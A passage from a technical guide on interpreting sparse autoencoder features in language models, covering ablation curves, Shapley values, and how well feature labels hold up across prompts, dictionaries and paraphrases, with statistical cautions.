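A cumulative ablation curve shows how the score changes as a researcher removes more features from a ranked list. Separate curves for supporting and opposing features keep their effects from cancelling, as the five-feature example shows.

| Features removed | Supporters only | Opposers only | Both, by absolute contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
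| 2 | −3 | 5.5 | −3 |
| 3 | – | – | −1 |
| 4 | – | – | 0 |

The separate curves move steadily in opposite directions, but the combined curve falls and then partly recovers, which could easily be mistaken for compensation by the model.

A researcher can detect interactions from a separate curve by comparing each step with the effect of removing that feature alone. With the ceiling of 3, removing *v* and then *u* gives scores of 3, 3 and 0, so the second removal lowers the score by 3, whereas removing *u* alone lowers it by 0.5. With the product, the scores are 6, 0 and 0, so the second removal has no effect.

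The curves need one run per feature, but matched controls multiply the number of runs. With 20 supporters, 20 opposers and 20 control sets at every point, one prompt requires 840 runs plus the original run. The curve also depends on the order of removal, and a late drop does not show which of the earlier features was the substitute.

### Pairwise and conditional ablation

Pairwise ablation directly measures the interaction between every two features. For *n* features, it takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 joint runs in addition to the single ablations. Fifty features require 1,225 joint runs, and the 384 active entries of a twelve-token prompt with 32 features per token require 73,536. Pairwise ablation can still miss interactions among larger groups. If any one of three features is enough to produce the prediction, removing one or two of them does not change the prediction.

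*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a method for finding backups that takes less computation. The researcher first chooses a set of important components, then ablates every other component twice, once with this set present and once with it removed. The components are ranked by how much their effect grows when the set is removed. This takes about two runs per candidate and includes interactions with the whole set, not just pairs.

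On GPT-2 small's backup heads, this method reached an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the tested scores from the intact model. The paper also proves that a backup with no effect in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, in which case no ranking based on these three values can separate the two.

The method measures the size of the change over all logits, so it does not give a sign. A researcher who already has a score can instead check whether removing the candidate lowers or raises it. The method also finds backups only for the set the researcher chose. With other starting sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC for the same backups fell to about 0.40.

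### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the score among all the features. Imagine starting with every feature set to zero and restoring them one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when its turn comes, over all possible orders. If *S*(*T*) is the score with only the features in the set *T* active, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(S(T \cup \{i\}) - S(T)\big)$$

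With the ceiling of 3, restoring *u* adds 3 if it is restored first and 0.5 if it is restored second, so its value is the average, 1.75. Restoring *v* adds 2.5 or 0, so its value is 1.25. With the product, each feature has a value of 3. In both examples, the values add up to the total score, a property that *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists among the method's advantages. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives an equivalent description, in which the features in an interaction share its effect equally.

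The main obstacle is the amount of computation. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes that the exact calculation needs every subset of features, so the number of runs grows exponentially. Ten features require 1,024 runs, and twenty require about a million. Sampling random orders takes fewer runs but gives only an estimate, and 100 orders of 50 features still take about 5,000 runs. Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated SHAP values for a small probe, which is much faster to run than a language model.

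Averaging over the orders in which features are restored can also hide the direction of a feature's effect in the actual run. Suppose the score is the absolute difference between *u* and *v*, and both are 2. The score is 0, and removing either feature raises it to 2, so both are opposers by ablation. But each feature adds 2 when restored first and subtracts 2 when restored second, so both Shapley values are zero. Shapley values also depend on runs with most features missing, where the model's vectors may be far from normal.

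Some variants keep more information about groups. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the Shapley-Taylor index, which scores sets of features as well as single ones, and Neuron Shapley, which applies the method to neurons or filters instead of parts of the input. *MinShap* (2026) deals with redundancy and covers SAE features, but it assumes that a feature that adds nothing to a small set of features also adds nothing to a larger set containing it. The ceiling example satisfies this assumption, but the product example violates it because *u* adds nothing alone and 6 once *v* is present. *MinShap* describes the assumption as natural for SAE features on the grounds that they behave almost additively. A researcher looking for interactions would first need to check that they do.

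For a single prompt, a practical compromise is to draw the two cumulative curves first, then rerun the single-feature ablations with the top supporters removed. Pairwise ablations or Shapley values are then feasible for the ten or so features whose effects changed most.

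## Whether a label holds on other prompts and in other dictionaries

An ablation on one prompt tests a claim about that prompt, for example that a feature supported "Sacramento" over "Albany" in one question. Researchers usually want to make a broader claim, such as that the feature supports the right answer in questions about capitals. Testing that claim requires more prompts. It may also require a second dictionary, because another SAE trained on the same model may not contain the same feature.

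### One prompt and many prompts

The sign of a feature's ablation effect determines its label on one prompt, but a general claim about the feature depends on how the effect varies across many prompts. Researchers often summarise these effects by their mean, which can hide large differences between prompts. The table shows how removing each of three features changes the score on four prompts.

| Feature | Changes in the score | Mean | Mean absolute change | Prompts where the score falls |
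|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2, −2, +2, +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Q | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 of 4 |
| R | −2, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 |

Feature P supports the prediction on two prompts and opposes it on the other two, so its mean effect is zero, even though removing it changes the odds between the two tokens by a factor of about 7 on every prompt. Features Q and R have the same mean effect and the same mean absolute change, but Q is a weak supporter on every prompt, while R matters on only one.

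The copy suppression head in GPT-2 small behaves like P, opposing "Mary" in one sentence and supporting "war" in another. When this happens, finding out how the two groups of prompts differ is more useful than averaging over them.

*PSF-Med* (2026) has a real example closer to R. It examines 158 cases in which a medical vision-language model changed its answer when the question was reworded. Removing one SAE feature's contribution from the reworded run recovered 44.8% of the decision margin on average (95% confidence interval 40.1% to 49.5%). That interval is for the average, and individual cases varied much more. Removing the contribution fully restored the original answer in 23 cases (15%) and did very little in some others.

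*Decodability is Not Causality* treats a feature as causal only if its effect has a consistent direction. That seems too strict, because it would exclude P. A consistent direction is evidence for a general label, but a feature can have a causal effect without one. The paper's results also vary by subject. Removing the features shared by its two rankings changed some answers in ten of twelve categories of statement, but changed more than 10% of the answers in only five.

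A general claim also needs a score that means the same thing on every prompt. The score can compare two fixed tokens, such as "Sacramento" and "Albany", or two roles, such as the right answer and the model's most likely wrong answer. When the score compares roles, a feature can support the right answer on every prompt even if that answer is a different word each time.

### Comparing one feature's effects across contexts

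*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduces a method for comparing a feature's effects on all the logits at once, called feature-effect geometry analysis (FEGA). The researchers zero the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active, and record how every token's logit changes. This gives one long vector per context. They scale each vector to length one and average the cosines between all pairs of the *n* resulting vectors *v*:

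$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If *C* is 1, removing the feature always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions. The researchers count a feature as having one shared direction if *C* is at least 0.8. If feature P's four effects lay along one line, with two pointing each way, two of the six pairs would have a cosine of +1 and four would have −1, so *C* would be −1/3. The researchers find such features with a separate test, which checks that the effects lie mostly along one line and that at least 15% of the contexts fall on each side.

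FEGA was applied to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B using three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. Some of the features were active in nearly all examples of tasks that the prompt itself defines, such as copying a random sequence of words. The others helped to represent which country a city is in.

| Features | Number analysed | One shared direction | One line, both signs | A few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
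| Prompt-defined tasks, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| City facts, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 12 | 1,078 |
| City facts, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 0 | 424 |
| City facts, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 2 | 530 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 city features (0.2%) had effects that shared one direction. Most of the rest had effects that were widely scattered or fitted none of the patterns FEGA looks for. Of the 239 features for prompt-defined tasks, 159 fitted none of these patterns.

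This is strong evidence that a feature's effect on the whole vocabulary varies with context, but much weaker evidence that its label as a supporter or opposer does too. For example, a feature that helps with copying might raise the logit of "apple" when the model is copying "apple" and of "car" when it is copying "car". The two vectors of logit changes would be nearly perpendicular, but the feature would support the right answer both times.

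The result of ablating nine features together is consistent with this explanation. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% when matched controls were ablated. Each prompt in that task assigned arbitrary labels to sets of words. For example, if the label for "produce" and "smell" was "find", the model had to answer "find" when both words appeared among distractors. The researchers selected features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of examples and zeroed all nine at that token.

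When the researchers removed the selected features, another token overtook the right answer in 81.6% of the examples, so the set as a whole had supported the right answer over that token. But FEGA didn't find a single shared direction for any of the nine features. Because the researchers removed the features together, the 81.6% figure doesn't show whether each one is a supporter, or on how many prompts.

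FEGA may also overstate the inconsistency. It scales every vector to length one, so tiny effects count as much as large ones, and it includes any effect above 10⁻¹². Some of the scatter could therefore come from contexts where the feature hardly mattered. A more direct test of a label would record the sign of one specified score in each context and exclude negligible effects.

### The same feature in another dictionary

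Delisle and Tan matched features between SAEs from different random starts by the similarity of their decoder directions, but similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests the effects directly. It uses two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so its figures may not apply to language models.

The study covers three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, with five SAEs for each. It samples 128 features from each SAE and pairs each feature with its match in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting. Each pair then goes through two separate ablations, one of the original feature and one of its match. If these change the network's output by *δ* and *δ′*, the error is

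$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with both sums running over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the original effect.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Sampled features that pass in all four other SAEs |
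|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

Chance doesn't explain these passes, because control pairs almost never passed. None of the 3,200 control pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and at most one of 2,560 passed when it was trained on artificial random data. After seeing the main results, the author added a control that shuffled the matches among the sampled features, and none of its 4,608 pairs passed.

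Even a close match often failed. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions did not pass. Two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image, or with different strength. An error computed at the SAE's own layer takes this into account:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the cosine between the decoder directions, *ρ* is the cosine between the two features' activations over all image positions, and *r* is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. With *c* = 0.95, *ρ* = 0.7 and *r* = 1, the error is 0.67, so the match is poor even though the directions are nearly identical. Applying the same limit of 0.25 to this error wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs per setting, and took about a hundredth of the time in layer 6 of DINOv2.

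Feature splitting, where several features in the second SAE together have the effect of the original one, seems to explain few of the failures. Replacing the match with up to eight features raised the number of passes in the third setting only from 1,790 to 1,795.

The pass rates probably understate how often two matched features would get the same label. If a match changed the output in the same direction but by twice as much, its error would be 1 and it would fail, even though both features would have the same label. For a language model, a researcher could repeat the ranking in a second SAE and check whether features with similar descriptions again appear as supporters. Until then, a label applies to a feature of one SAE, and researchers should name that SAE when they report the label.

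### Features that drop out under paraphrase

Even within one dictionary, a feature can be active on one wording of a sentence and inactive on another. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026) measured how often this happens in TopK SAEs. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning. They averaged GPT-2's layer-8 vectors over each text and encoded the average. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it is active on the paraphrase, given that it was active on the original.

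For rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors, average sensitivity fell from 64.5% in SAEs with a *k* of 32 to 49.7% in those with a *k* of 128. The number of features in the dictionary made little difference. Selecting more features makes them less reliable because a larger *k* moves the cutoff down to where many features have similar values, and a slight change in wording can then swap the last selected feature with the first rejected one. The values of these two features differed by less than 0.01 in 54% of texts with a *k* of 128, compared with about 10% with a *k* of 32.

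Huang and colleagues confirmed this by dividing active features into eight groups by their distance above the cutoff. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% of features dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. Similarly, in a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, the dropout rate fell from 61.8% for the features nearest their thresholds to 1.5% for the farthest. Qwen2.5-1.5B was less fragile, and its rare features had a sensitivity of 92.9% even with a *k* of 128.

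A top-10 list by activation should be fairly stable, because the most active features are far above the cutoff. A list by signed contribution is less stable, since a weakly active feature with a steep slope can rank high. In the five-feature example, E has the lowest activation, 1, but is the strongest opposer. Suppose the SAE has a *k* of 5 and a sixth feature just misses selection with a value of 0.98. If a paraphrase hardly changes the model's vector but raises that value to 1.01 and leaves E at 1, the SAE selects the sixth feature and sets E to zero, which removes the strongest opposer from the list.

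Most of what E represented would then be in the reconstruction error, where the model could still use it. To check this, a researcher can look at the encoder's values before selection, or subtract E's decoder direction at its former strength from the new vector and measure the score.

These dropout rates are for vectors averaged over a whole text, so they may differ for single token positions. They also describe whether a feature is active, not how much effect it has. In *From Correlation to Cause*, ten name features were active on every paraphrased prompt in which their name was the right answer, yet their ablation effects differed widely.

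### Choosing features on one set of prompts and testing them on another

If a researcher picks the features with the largest effects on some prompts, those effects will usually shrink on new prompts, because some of them were large by luck. The same can happen when a researcher chooses a training method. Huang and colleagues developed a way to train SAEs whose features drop out less often. On the 148 pairs of texts they used to choose its settings, the method raised the sensitivity of rare features by 12.3 percentage points. On 1,712 new pairs, the gain was 8.8 points. The new texts may also have been harder, since the ordinary SAE did worse on them too.

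To test whether a label holds on other prompts, researchers can choose features on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for testing. The two sets should also differ in wording if the claim is meant to extend beyond one template, because changing only the names in a fixed sentence tests whether the label holds for other names, not for other wording.

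Testing many features creates a separate problem. If a researcher tests 384 features at the 5% level and none of them has any effect, about 19 will still appear significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues applied within each task when selecting features by a statistical method, limits the share of such false discoveries. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *j* for which

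$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m}\,q$$

and keeps the first *j* features. Under standard assumptions about how the tests depend on each other, the expected share of false discoveries among them is at most *q*. With 384 features and a *q* of 0.05, a single feature would need a p-value below about 0.00013 to pass alone, while ten features could pass together if all their p-values were below 0.0013.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses another method, called knockoffs. It creates an artificial copy of each feature that preserves the correlations between features but has no relation of its own to the outcome, then selects the features that clearly outperform their copies. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, it selected 129 of 512 features for classifying sentiment in Pythia-70M, so on average at most about 13 of them should be false discoveries. This guarantee relies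 on modelling the activations as Gaussian, which is doubtful because most of them are zero. The method tests only whether a feature is associated with sentiment, so a selected feature would still need an ablation to test whether it affects the model's prediction.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by adding prompts until a result looks convincing, because an ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of prompts in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals for intervention experiments that remain valid when researchers check results as they go or direct testing towards suspected failures. In tests that included GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

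The most useful addition to a supporter's or opposer's mean effect is the share of prompts on which the sign holds. If removing a feature lowers the score on 18 of 20 independent prompts, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a fair coin tossed 20 times would give at least 18 heads only about once in 5,000 attempts. A count of 14 is much weaker evidence, since a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time. A fair coin is too weak a baseline if ablation causes general damage. If removing matched controls lowers the score on 13 of the same 20 prompts, a count of 14 is hardly evidence that the feature is a supporter.

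A report should separately count the prompts on which the feature is inactive. A full report might read: "The feature was active on 30 of 40 new prompts. Removing it lowered the right answer's score relative to its closest rival's on 27 of those 30, and the average drop over all 30 was 0.6. Removing matched controls lowered the relative score on 16 of the 30."
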